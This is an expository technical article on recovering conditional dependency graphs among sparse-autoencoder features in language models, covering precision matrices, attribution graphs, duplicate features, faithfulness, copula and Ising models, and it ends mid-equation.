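# When Sparse Estimation Recovers True Dependency Graphs Among Learned Features

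## Learned features, conditional dependence and graphs

A feature dependency graph shows how the internal features of a neural network relate to one another. Each node is a feature that researchers have extracted from the network. An edge joins two features when one still helps predict the other after the values of all the remaining features are known. Biologists draw graphs of this kind for genes, and psychologists draw them for symptoms. Their use for language models is newer, and there the nodes are usually features extracted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

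### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. The vector's individual coordinates, called neurons, are poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual explanation, superposition: the network represents more features than the vector has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. To try to separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild activation vectors from a much larger dictionary of directions, using only a few at once.

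Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)\,W_{dec} + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which gives every feature in the dictionary a raw score. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. The result is $f(x)$, a list of one activation per feature, and a feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero. The decoder has one direction for each feature. It scales each firing feature's direction by the feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant vector to get the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Few features fire on any given token. The LessWrong post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* reports that about 134 of roughly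 131,000 features fire on an average token in one layer of a Gemma 2 model.

Training minimizes a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activations that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. There is a trade-off between the two, because a dictionary of a given size reconstructs better when more of its features can be active.

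SAE designs differ mostly in $\sigma$. The original design uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU alone does not keep the number of firing features low, so this design relies on the penalty to do so, with $S$ as the sum of the activations. Because the penalty grows with the size of an activation, training pushes activations down even where the feature is plainly present, a side effect known as shrinkage.

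TopK encoders drop the penalty and instead keep the $k$ highest scores on each token, setting the rest to zero. This fixes the number of firing features in advance, but a token that carries little information gets as many as one that carries a lot. BatchTopK relaxes this limit by keeping the $N \times k$ highest scores across a batch of $N$ tokens, wherever they occur. In experiments by Bussmann and colleagues, some tokens ended up with a single firing feature and others with more than 80.

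A toy case shows the difference. Take a dictionary of four features, a batch of two tokens, and $k = 2$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 5, 3, 2, −1 | 1, 0.5, −2, −3 |
| After ReLU | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| After TopK | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| After BatchTopK | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The third feature has a score of 2 on the first token under every rule, yet under TopK it does not fire, because two other features scored higher. With ReLU, whether a feature fires depends only on its own score. With TopK, it also depends on the other features' scores, so the rule itself makes features depend on one another before anyone has measured a relation between them. BatchTopK does the same during training. Afterwards, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches, so that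 whether a feature fires again depends only on its own score. JumpReLU encoders use thresholds from the start and learn a separate one for each feature. They matter in practice because Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, the large open collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, use them, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Shi and colleagues prefer to call the entries in an SAE's dictionary "latents" rather than "features", because whether they match the network's own features is itself in question. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining the same SAE on the same data from a different random initialization often recovers fewer than half of the features, and the frequent and clear ones are the most likely to reappear. The nodes of a feature graph are therefore already estimates before any edges are added.

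### Why a list is not enough

SAE dictionaries are very large. One that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve write in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) that a single sentence can activate thousands of features across a model, and that many of the most active ones track punctuation or formatting. Features for related ideas are also scattered through the dictionary, so reading entries one at a time does little to show which concepts a model groups together or which ones connect two topics.

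A deeper worry than the practical one is that dictionary learning ignores how features relate to one another. It treats an activation as "a bag of features", a phrase that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) borrows from linguistics. But the features' relative positions seem to reflect both what they mean and how the network uses them. How much this matters is unsettled. If understanding a network requires knowing how every feature relates to every other, ignoring these relations is a serious obstacle. A list of features with notes on how close neighbours relate might be enough if only those relations are needed.

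Relations between features could also expose defects in the dictionary that are invisible in a list where every entry looks separate. SAEs often learn the same concept twice, split it into narrower variants as the dictionary grows, or learn a specific feature that fires in place of a general one (absorption).

The easiest relations to compute involve two features at a time. One is the angle between their directions. Another is how often they occur in the same sentences, which Winnicki and colleagues count for their map of a biology textbook. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) computes mutual information, a measure of how much the firing of one feature reduces uncertainty about the firing of the other, and keeps the strongest one percent of pairs. These are all reasonable ways to find groups of similar features, but they don't account for the other features active on the same tokens.

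### Marginal and conditional dependence

Two features are marginally dependent when knowing the value of one changes the odds for the other, with nothing else taken into account. Suppose one feature fires on 1 percent of tokens and another on 2 percent. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.02 percent of tokens. If they fire together on 0.5 percent, which is 25 times as often, they are strongly dependent.

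That number says nothing about why. Perhaps the two features have a specific link. Or perhaps both respond to legal text, and any two features with that habit would show the same excess. Conditional dependence separates these cases. Write $X_i$ and $X_j$ for the activations of two features and $X_{rest}$ for the activations of all the others. The two are conditionally independent when

$$P(X_i \mid X_j, X_{rest}) = P(X_i \mid X_{rest}),$$

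which is to say that once the others are known, $X_j$ adds nothing to the prediction of $X_i$. If the equality fails, the two features are conditionally dependent.

The dependency graph has an undirected edge between two features exactly when they are conditionally dependent given all the other features. Statisticians call this the conditional independence graph. In 1972, Dempster introduced the problem of finding it from data and named the problem covariance selection, according to *Bayesian Structure Learning in Undirected Gaussian Graphical Models* (2023).

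Most of the information in such a graph is in its missing edges, each of which means that two features are independent given all the others. Under a mild condition, these pairwise independences imply stronger ones. Drton and Maathuis (2016), in *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling*, explain that a feature's neighbours then contain everything useful for predicting it, so the rest of the dictionary can be ignored. Likewise, if every path between two groups of features runs through a third group, the first two are independent given the third. For on/off variables, the condition is that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. A TopK encoder violates this condition because it never lets more than $k$ features fire at once.

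### A chain of three features

Take three features, A, B and C. B responds to legal text in general, A to mentions of judges, and C to mentions of contracts. Suppose that A and C both depend on B and have no other connection. Put all three on a common scale with mean zero and variance one, and let

$$A = 0.8\,B + \text{noise}, \qquad C = 0.8\,B + \text{noise},$$

where the two noise terms are independent of B and of each other. (Real activations are mostly zeros and look nothing like this, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow with bell-shaped, or Gaussian, variables.)

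A and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with B, and their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A graph that joins every pair with a correlation above 0.5 would therefore contain all three edges, including one between judges and contracts, which are not directly dependent on each other.

Partial correlation removes it. The procedure is to predict A from B, predict C from B, and correlate what is left over from the two predictions. With only one variable to hold fixed there is a short formula:

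$$\rho_{AC \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AC} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.36}} = 0.$$

The 0.64 correlation between A and C came entirely through B. The same formula gives A and B a partial correlation of 0.62 given C, which is lower than their plain correlation but well above zero, so the graph keeps the edge between them. It also keeps the edge between B and C. The dependency graph is the chain A–B–C.

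These correlations do not determine the direction of influence. If A drove B and B drove C with the same strengths, the correlations and the graph would be the same. Two features can also share an edge in the dependency graph without being correlated, because conditioning can create dependence as well as remove it. Suppose A and C are independent and both feed into B, each with a correlation of 0.6 to it. The correlation between A and C is zero, but their partial correlation given B is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. If B is high and A is low, C is probably what raised B.

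### The precision matrix

With thousands of features, nobody works out partial correlations one formula at a time. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ lists how every pair of variables varies together, and it mixes direct links with indirect ones. Its inverse, the precision matrix $K = \Sigma^{-1}$, sorts them out for all pairs at once. Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues (2016), in *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data*, give the link between its entries and the partial correlations:

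$$\rho_{ij \cdot rest} = -\frac{k_{ij}}{\sqrt{k_{ii}\,k_{jj}}}.$$

A zero in row $i$, column $j$ of the precision matrix means a partial correlation of zero. The minus sign is easy to trip over, as a negative entry stands for a positive partial correlation. For the chain, the two matrices are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.64 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 4.56 & -2.22 \\ 0 & -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

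Every entry of $\Sigma$ is well above zero, but the entry of $K$ for A and C is zero. For A and B, the formula gives $2.22/\sqrt{2.78 \times 4.56}$, which is the 0.62 found above.

The same matrix also gives the coefficients of the ordinary linear regression of each feature on all the others. Waldorp and Marsman show in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) that when feature $i$ is the one predicted, the coefficient on feature $j$ is $-k_{ij}/k_{ii}$. Predicting A from B and C gives a coefficient of 0.8 on B and zero on C. One can therefore find the edges without inverting the covariance matrix, by running one regression per feature and checking which coefficients are nonzero.

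For Gaussian variables, a zero in the precision matrix is equivalent to conditional independence. For other variables, a zero means only that no linear prediction remains, and two features may still depend on each other nonlinearly. This is a limitation for SAE activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) avoids the Gaussian assumption by using only whether each feature fires. It models these on/off variables with an Ising model, which has one parameter per variable and one coupling per pair. The couplings play the role of the precision entries used here.

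### From a sample to a graph

All of this assumes that the true covariance matrix is known, which it never is with real data. Epskamp and colleagues point out that inverting a covariance matrix from a sample produces no exact zeros, so every pair of variables gets an edge, however weak. If there are fewer tokens than features, the sample matrix has no inverse. Even a modest dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Sparse estimators such as the lasso address this with a penalty that sets weak links to exactly zero. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a sparse estimator to SAE features.

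The estimated edges can mislead for three reasons. First, the lasso returns a sparse graph whether or not the true network is sparse, as *Estimating psychopathological networks* (2016) demonstrates with dense networks. A sparse estimate is therefore not evidence of a sparse network, and which edges survive depends partly on how strong a penalty the researcher chose. Second, the dictionary may omit a common cause. If it lacked feature B, nothing would account for the correlation of 0.64 between A and C, and an edge would appear between them. Waldorp and Marsman prove that, for Gaussian variables, a single hidden cause acting on all the observed ones links every pair. Third, treating the dictionary as a flat list hides structure among the features. A single concept can take many features to represent, and a narrow feature can belong under several broader ones at once, a case that *When Trees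 Are Not Enough* (2026) addresses. An edge may then join two fragments of one concept that appear in the graph as separate but related things.

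## Deciding what an edge should mean

Dependence given all the other features is only one of the relations that researchers draw as edges. Some graphs connect features that are active together, some connect a specific concept to a more general one, and some connect features when one helps the network compute the other. These graphs look alike, but two features can be connected in one and not in another.

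### Four relations between features

Co-firing is the easiest kind of edge to measure. Winnicki and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which is the number of sentences where both features appear divided by the number where at least one does. They then keep each feature's strongest links. Groups of co-firing features can be informative. For example, *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* reports a cluster of features in the language model GPT-2 Small that seems to track the position within a web address.

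An edge in the dependency graph means that two features are conditionally dependent. Two features that fire together have no edge between them if other features account for the link.

An implication edge runs from a specific feature to a general one that fires whenever the specific one does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) estimates these edges from conditional probabilities of firing, leaving out features that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples because their probabilities are unreliable. It then deletes every edge that a longer path makes redundant, such as poodle to animal when there are edges from poodle to dog and from dog to animal. Firing alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy, since a feature that fires on nearly every token would count as the parent of everything. *Tree SAE* (2026) therefore also requires the decoder directions of both features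 to help reconstruct the specific concept.

Computational influence means that a change to one feature's activation, made inside the network, would change the activation of another.

All four can give different answers for the same pair of features. Suppose one layer has a feature for legal text and the next has a feature for contracts. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the legal-text feature fires on 2,000, and the contracts feature fires on 200 of those. Suppose also that the network uses the legal-text feature to compute the contracts feature, and that the later layer has its own legal-text feature, which fires on exactly the same tokens as the earlier one. Such copies are expected because each layer adds to the activation vector rather than replacing it.

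| Relation | Result for the pair |
|---|---|
| Co-firing | An undirected edge. They fire together on 200 tokens, and chance would give 4. |
| Conditional dependence | No edge. Given the copy in the later layer, the earlier legal-text feature adds nothing. |
| Implication | An arrow from contracts to legal text. |
| Computational influence | An arrow from legal text to contracts. |

Even these answers depend on the details of the measurement. The pair's Jaccard index is only 200/2,000, or 0.1, because most legal text isn't about contracts, so a strict cut-off would drop the co-firing edge. The implication can also disappear, as it did in a toy experiment in the post *Broken Latents*. A small SAE was trained on data where a child feature never appeared without its parent, but the SAE's entry for the parent ended up firing only when the child was absent, so the two learned features never fired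 together.

### Attribution graphs

The best-known graphs of computational influence are the attribution graphs that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built for models at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. Their features come from a transcoder, which is related to an SAE but predicts a network block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. The transcoder can then replace the block, and its features become steps in the computation.

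The graph describes the model's run on one prompt. The researchers hold two things fixed at the values they had on that prompt: the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the activation vectors. With these fixed, the effect of an earlier feature $s$ on the raw score of a later feature $t$ is a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

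where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the output of $s$ feeds the encoder of $t$. Edges also come from the prompt's tokens and from "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. In one example the model had to complete an acronym for the made-up National Digital Analytics Group. The graph had paths running from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG".

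Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph can show that an earlier "Sally" in the prompt led the model to say "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. (OpenMOSS, a research group, has since added nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can generate the extended graphs for one small model.) The graph also shows only features that fired, so it omits features whose suppression mattered.

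An edge of this kind is a derivative, so it describes the effect of small changes. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested larger changes by setting a single feature to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs. In 74 to 89 percent of cases, a different set of features then fired at the next layer, but the standard graph keeps the original set. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Recomputing which features are in the top $k$ reduced the error to 0.121, although the corrected activations were worse at predicting the model's own output on a grammar task.

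A bigger difference from a dependency graph is that an attribution graph covers one prompt. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied the task of working out which of two named people receives something, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that three models answered correctly. The circuits changed with the structure of the prompt, and no single circuit served the whole task. A dependency graph pools all of these prompts. CircuitLasso, a method from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* by Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), also pools prompts, using lasso regression to estimate one circuit per task.

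The part of $w_{s \to t}$ that doesn't pass through attention is the same on every input, but it isn't enough on its own to give a reliable graph across all prompts. Millions of features share the same activation vector, and Ameisen and colleagues found that two features can have a large weight between them without ever firing on the same text. They therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. This makes many more of the connections interpretable, but the edge again partly measures co-firing. The adjusted weight also misses inhibition, because if one feature reliably stops another from firing, the two never fire together and their connection gets a weight of zero.

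### Edges within one layer

Most dependency graphs for SAE features cover a single layer. An edge in such a graph has to come from shared inputs in earlier layers, regularities in the text, or the encoder itself, as when TopK limits how many features can be active at once. It can't represent computational influence, because the encoder computes every feature in the layer from the same activation vector in one step, so no feature is an input to any other. This also holds across tokens, because attention carries information from one token to a later one only on the way to the next layer.

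For this reason, Winnicki and colleagues build a mechanism graph separate from their co-occurrence graph. The mechanism graph uses a transcoder to connect features in layer 20 of a Gemma model to features in layer 21. They draw an arrow for a given sentence by combining evidence that the source feature, the target feature and a transcoder feature linking them are all active on that sentence.

### Where the randomness comes from

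A dependency graph describes a probability distribution, but a trained network gives the same activations every time it reads the same text. In an ordinary regression, the error term represents noise. Yin and colleagues point out that in a language model, it is only the error from treating a nonlinear computation as linear.

The distribution comes from the choice of text. If we draw a token at random from a corpus and record the activation of every feature, the result is a random vector with a joint distribution. The graph therefore depends on both the model and the corpus. For example, in a corpus made up entirely of contracts, a legal-text feature might fire with the same strength on every token. That feature would have no edges, because its activation would be constant.

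### More features than dimensions

Determinism causes a more serious problem for the precision matrix. Before the encoder sets anything to zero, the raw scores are $p = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$, and their covariance matrix is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p) = W_{enc}\,\Sigma_x\,W_{enc}^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activation vector $x$. The rank of this matrix can't exceed the number of dimensions of $x$. Pythia-70M has activation vectors of 512 dimensions, and the public SAEs that Li tested on it have 32,768 features. The covariance matrix of the scores therefore has 32,768 rows but a rank of at most 512. It has no inverse, and more data will not give it one.

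The definition of the dependency graph in terms of conditional probabilities still applies, but it gives a graph with no edges, even though the scores are about as dependent as variables can be. In general, any 512 scores are enough to solve for $x$, which determines every other score. So once all the scores except two are given, those two are constants, and constants are independent of each other.

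The nonlinearity avoids most of this problem. A feature that fires still provides an exact equation about $x$, but one that doesn't fire shows only that its score was too low. Li's SAEs let 16 features fire on each token, which leaves 16 equations for 512 unknowns. The other features then no longer determine the values of a given pair, and the covariance matrix can have an inverse. For example, if $x$ is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian variable, the scores $x$ and $-x$ have a correlation of −1 and a singular covariance matrix. After ReLU their correlation is about −0.47, and the inverse exists. Features that never fire still have to be left out, because a variable with zero variance makes the matrix singular.

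What often remains is a matrix that is almost singular. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) expects near-deterministic relations wherever variables are nearly indistinguishable, as with measurements at neighbouring points on a map. SAEs that learn one concept twice produce the same situation. Suppose A and B are two versions of a feature, with a correlation of 0.99, and a third feature C depends only on A, with a correlation of 0.6. C's correlation with B is then 0.594. The partial correlation between A and C, given B, is

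$$\frac{0.6 - 0.99 \times 0.594}{\sqrt{(1-0.99^2)(1-0.594^2)}} \approx 0.11.$$

Suppose a dictionary has three features, A, B and C. A and B have a correlation of 0.99, and B is related to C only through A. If the correlation between A and C is 0.6, the correlation between B and C is 0.594. An edge between A and C based on their partial correlation given B would then have a weight of only about 0.11, compared with 0.6 if B weren't in the dictionary. If the correlation between A and B were 0.999, the weight would drop to about 0.03. Sampling error could also easily put the edge in the wrong place. If it swapped the 0.6 and the 0.594, the graph would join C to B instead of to A.

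### When two features are duplicates

Now suppose A and B are identical, both firing on the same 10 percent of tokens, and C fires on 80 percent of those tokens and 5 percent of the rest. C depends on both A and B. But given B, A adds nothing to the prediction of C, so C is independent of A given B, and likewise of B given A. The dependency graph therefore has an edge between A and B but no edge to C, just as it would if C were unrelated to both.

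Causal discovery has the same problem. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain from X to Y to Z in which Y is a function of X. The PC algorithm, a standard method that deletes the edge between two variables if they test as conditionally independent, removes both possible edges to Z, the one from X and the one from Y.

A better measure of edge strength won't help, according to a proof in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (Wang and Wang, 2017). The paper works with the Markov boundary of a variable, a smallest set of other variables that makes all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. C has two of these, one containing only A and the other only B. When a variable belongs to some of the boundaries but not all, no measure of its strength can be computed from the distribution, be right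 whenever the boundary is unique, and change only slightly when the distribution does. Wang and Wang show why by adding a tiny amount of noise to every variable outside one boundary, which makes that boundary the only one. Adding noise to B therefore gives A the whole edge, and vice versa. So when two SAE features are near-duplicates, which one gets the edge can depend on which one the encoder happens to track slightly more cleanly.

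Wang and Wang also offer a test for whether C has more than one Markov boundary. The test is to find one boundary, remove one of its members from the data, and search again. If the old boundary adds no information about C beyond what the new one gives, C has multiple boundaries, and its edges need to be read cautiously.

### The intersection property and positivity

The rule that fails for duplicates is the intersection property. Writing $S$ for the remaining features, Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, states it as

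$$C \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid (B, S) \;\text{ and }\; C \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid (A, S) \;\Rightarrow\; C \perp\!\!\!\perp (A, B) \mid S,$$

where the symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of". In words, if A adds nothing given B, and B adds nothing given A, then the two together add nothing. This is the step that lets someone go from missing edges between pairs to statements about a whole neighbourhood. The opposite step needs no such assumption, as *High-dimensional Statistical Inference and Variable Selection Using Sufficient Dimension Association* (2024) explains.

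The usual way to guarantee the rule is to assume positivity, the earlier condition that every combination of values can occur. Duplicates violate it because A never fires without B. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that, under positivity, the pairwise graph is the smallest one whose separations all correspond to real independences. The target graph then exists in the full sense and is unique.

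SAE features often break positivity, and not only under TopK. For example, a specific feature may never fire without its general one. But positivity is stronger than necessary. Peters gives the exact condition, which is easy to check for two on/off features. For a given setting of the other features, the rule is safe if one can get from any combination that occurs to any other by changing one feature at a time, passing only through combinations that also occur. A nested pair passes, since the route from neither firing to both firing goes through the general feature firing alone. Duplicates fail because neither ever fires alone.

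Two features can make each other redundant without being exact copies. In Peters' example, A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3, and a third variable depends only on whether B is positive. A and B always have the same sign, so once either is known, the other adds no information about the third variable. The same would be true of two SAE features that fire on the same tokens with different strengths, if a third feature depends only on whether they fire. Whole groups of features can also be redundant. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) cites a theorem that the intersection property holds exactly when no two sets of variables carry equivalent information about a target. A general dog feature and a complete set of breed features could carry equivalent information about some targets.

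### Faithfulness and dependence among three features

Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the true graph. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, contrast it with the converse, the Markov condition, under which every separation in the graph produces an independence in the data. Duplicates violate faithfulness because they create independences that no missing connection explains. Exclusive-or relations also violate it, even without duplicates.

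A hypothetical dataset contains short factual sentences. Half are built on a true claim and half on a false one, and half of each group contains the word "not". One feature fires if the underlying claim is true, another if the sentence is negated, and a third if the sentence as written is true. The third should fire when exactly one of the other two does, but it is wrong 10 percent of the time. Its chances of firing are then as follows.

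| | Not negated | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Claim false | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row and each column averages 0.5. Knowing only that the claim is true, or only that the sentence is negated, therefore doesn't help predict whether the third feature fires. All three pairs are independent, so a graph based on co-firing beyond chance has no edges. But Marx and colleagues prove that in triples like this every pair becomes dependent once the third variable is given, so the dependency graph is by definition a full triangle.

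The common estimators will not find that triangle. No two features are correlated, so the covariance matrix and its inverse are diagonal, and every partial correlation is zero. An Ising model like the one that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* fits to SAE features also misses it, because every pair looks independent and the best fit sets all the pairwise couplings to zero, however much data there is.

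Sparse firing reduces this danger. If the first two features each fired on 1 percent of tokens, they would almost never fire together, and a third feature that computed their exclusive-or without error would fire on 99 percent of the tokens where the first one fired and 1 percent of the others. Any pairwise method would detect that dependence. Exclusive-or is a problem mainly in balanced datasets such as the one above, which researchers often construct on purpose. Marx and colleagues cite results showing that exact violations of faithfulness have probability zero in the standard linear Gaussian and discrete models, but that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples. They propose testing each variable against pairs of others as well as against single ones. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, this would require checking about 730 billion triples.

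## Choosing a probability model for sparse activations

The precision matrix is guaranteed to match the dependency graph for Gaussian variables, but SAE activations are far from Gaussian. In the Gemma 2 layer mentioned earlier, an average feature is positive on about one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest. Two such features can be conditionally independent and still have a nonzero entry in the precision matrix.

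### How a straight line creates an edge

Suppose feature C has an activation of 0 on 80 percent of tokens, 1 on 10 percent and 5 on 10 percent. (Real features fire much less often, but these numbers are easier to follow.) Features A and B have activations of 0 or 1. Each fires on 90 percent of the tokens where C fires, whether C's activation is 1 or 5, and on 10 percent of the others. For any given value of C, A and B fire independently, so the dependency graph has no edge between them.

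Partial correlation removes only what a straight line in C can predict, and here the true relationship is a step.

| Activation of C | Actual chance that A fires | Prediction of the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

When C is 1, the line's prediction is far too low for both A and B, so their residuals tend to be high together. The partial correlation between A and B given C is 0.29, and collecting more data will not reduce it.

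This could not happen if C took only two values, because a straight line can pass through any two points. If we replace C with a variable for whether it fires, the partial correlation in this example becomes exactly zero.

### The Gaussian model

One option is to fit a Gaussian model anyway and interpret an edge only as meaning that one feature improves the best linear prediction of the other. This is often worth knowing, but it differs from conditional dependence. In the example above, the Gaussian model has an edge between conditionally independent features, and in the earlier example with true and negated claims, it misses three edges.

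The harm from using the wrong model depends on the data. *Conditional Independence Estimates for the Generalized Nonparanormal* (Shah, Lladser and Morrison, 2025) starts with eight Gaussian variables whose dependency graph is a ring, then cubes each variable. In the precision matrix of the cubes, the entries for edges are 0.0018 and those for pairs without an edge are smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, so a cut-off still separates the two groups. But the dependence in this ring is weak, since each edge's entry in the original precision matrix is only 1/22 of the diagonal entries. The paper's proof needs such weak dependence, and it covers smooth transformations, whereas ReLU has a corner at zero.

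### Gaussian copulas

A Gaussian copula model, also called a nonparanormal, allows each variable its own scale. Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman (2009), in *The Nonparanormal*, assume that there are functions $f_1, \dots, f_p$ for which

$$(f_1(X_1), \dots, f_p(X_p)) \sim N(\mu, \Sigma).$$

If the functions are increasing and smooth, they only relabel the values of each variable, so they don't change which variables are conditionally independent. The zeros of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are then exactly the missing edges among the original variables. For example, in the ring of cubes, taking cube roots would restore the original graph.

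The functions don't need to be known in advance. One method converts each variable to ranks, then spaces the ranks like the values of a Gaussian variable. Another uses only rank correlations. In *The Nonparanormal SKEPTIC*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2012) proved that the second method converges at the same rate as the best Gaussian methods, so they recommend it even for data that might be Gaussian.

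SAE activations are hard to model because they contain so many zeros. If a feature is zero on 99 percent of tokens, those tokens all tie for the same rank, and no increasing function can make the feature's activations normally distributed. For this reason, *A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (2024) rules out the ordinary copula for such data.

The truncated version treats a zero as a value too low to register. Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, developed it for biological measurements with many zeros. Each observed variable $X_j$ has a hidden variable $U_j$ behind it and a threshold $c_j$:

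$$X_j = \begin{cases} U_j & \text{if } U_j > c_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the hidden variables follow an ordinary Gaussian copula. The share of zeros gives the threshold. A feature that is zero on 99 percent of tokens has a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean on the Gaussian scale.

Yoon and colleagues estimate the hidden correlation of two features from Kendall's tau, which compares tokens two at a time and measures how often the token with more of one feature also has more of the other. The expected value of tau is a known increasing function of the hidden correlation, so they can invert that function to estimate the correlation. The guarantee for this estimate requires that no hidden correlation is too close to 1 or −1 and that no threshold is too extreme. The first condition is hard to meet with near-duplicate features, and the second is hard to meet with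 very rare ones.

An edge in this model means that the hidden variables of two features are dependent given all the other hidden variables. With a JumpReLU encoder, the natural choice of hidden variable is the feature's raw score, but the raw scores of a whole dictionary have a covariance matrix with no inverse. The procedure would still return an invertible matrix, because its last step mixes in 1 percent of the identity matrix, but the resulting graph could depend heavily on that 1 percent. The truncated copula is therefore better suited to a selection of far fewer features than the activation vector has dimensions.

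A second limitation of the truncated copula is that it uses a single correlation to describe both how often two features fire together and how their strengths are related when they do. Real features may not behave like this. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial features by thresholding correlated Gaussian variables to decide which features fire, then drawing the strength of each firing feature separately. Without the optional hierarchy, two features can fire together often even if their strengths are unrelated. Under the truncated copula, if two features fire together more often than chance would predict, their strengths should also rise together. One can easily check this in real data by plotting the two strengths on the tokens where both features fire.

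### The Ising model

The Ising model ignores strength. Let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires on a token and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of firing is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_p) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, x_i x_j\Big).$$

Each feature has a field, $h_i$, and each pair has a coupling, $J_{ij}$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all $2^p$ patterns add up to 1.

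The parameters are easier to interpret through the odds that one feature fires, given all the others:

$$\log \frac{P(x_i = 1 \mid x_{rest})}{P(x_i = 0 \mid x_{rest})} = h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, x_j.$$

The field is the log odds of firing when no other feature fires, so for most SAE features it is strongly negative. The coupling is how much the firing of $j$ adds to the log odds for $i$. If it is positive, the firing of either feature makes the other more likely. If it is negative, each makes the other less likely, and if it is zero, there is no edge. For example, a feature with a field of −4.1 and two neighbours, each with a coupling of 2, fires on 1.6 percent of tokens where neither neighbour fires, 11 percent where one does and 48 percent where both do.

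Some researchers code the two states as −1 and 1, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* does, and this changes what the numbers mean. Haslbeck, Epskamp and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting the Ising Model*, fitted both versions to the same table of two variables. With 0 and 1, the fields were 0.251 and the coupling was 0.770. With −1 and 1, the fields were 0.318 and the coupling was 0.193. The conversion is

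$$J_{ij}^{\pm} = \tfrac{1}{4} J_{ij}, \qquad h_i^{\pm} = \tfrac{1}{2} h_i + \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij},$$

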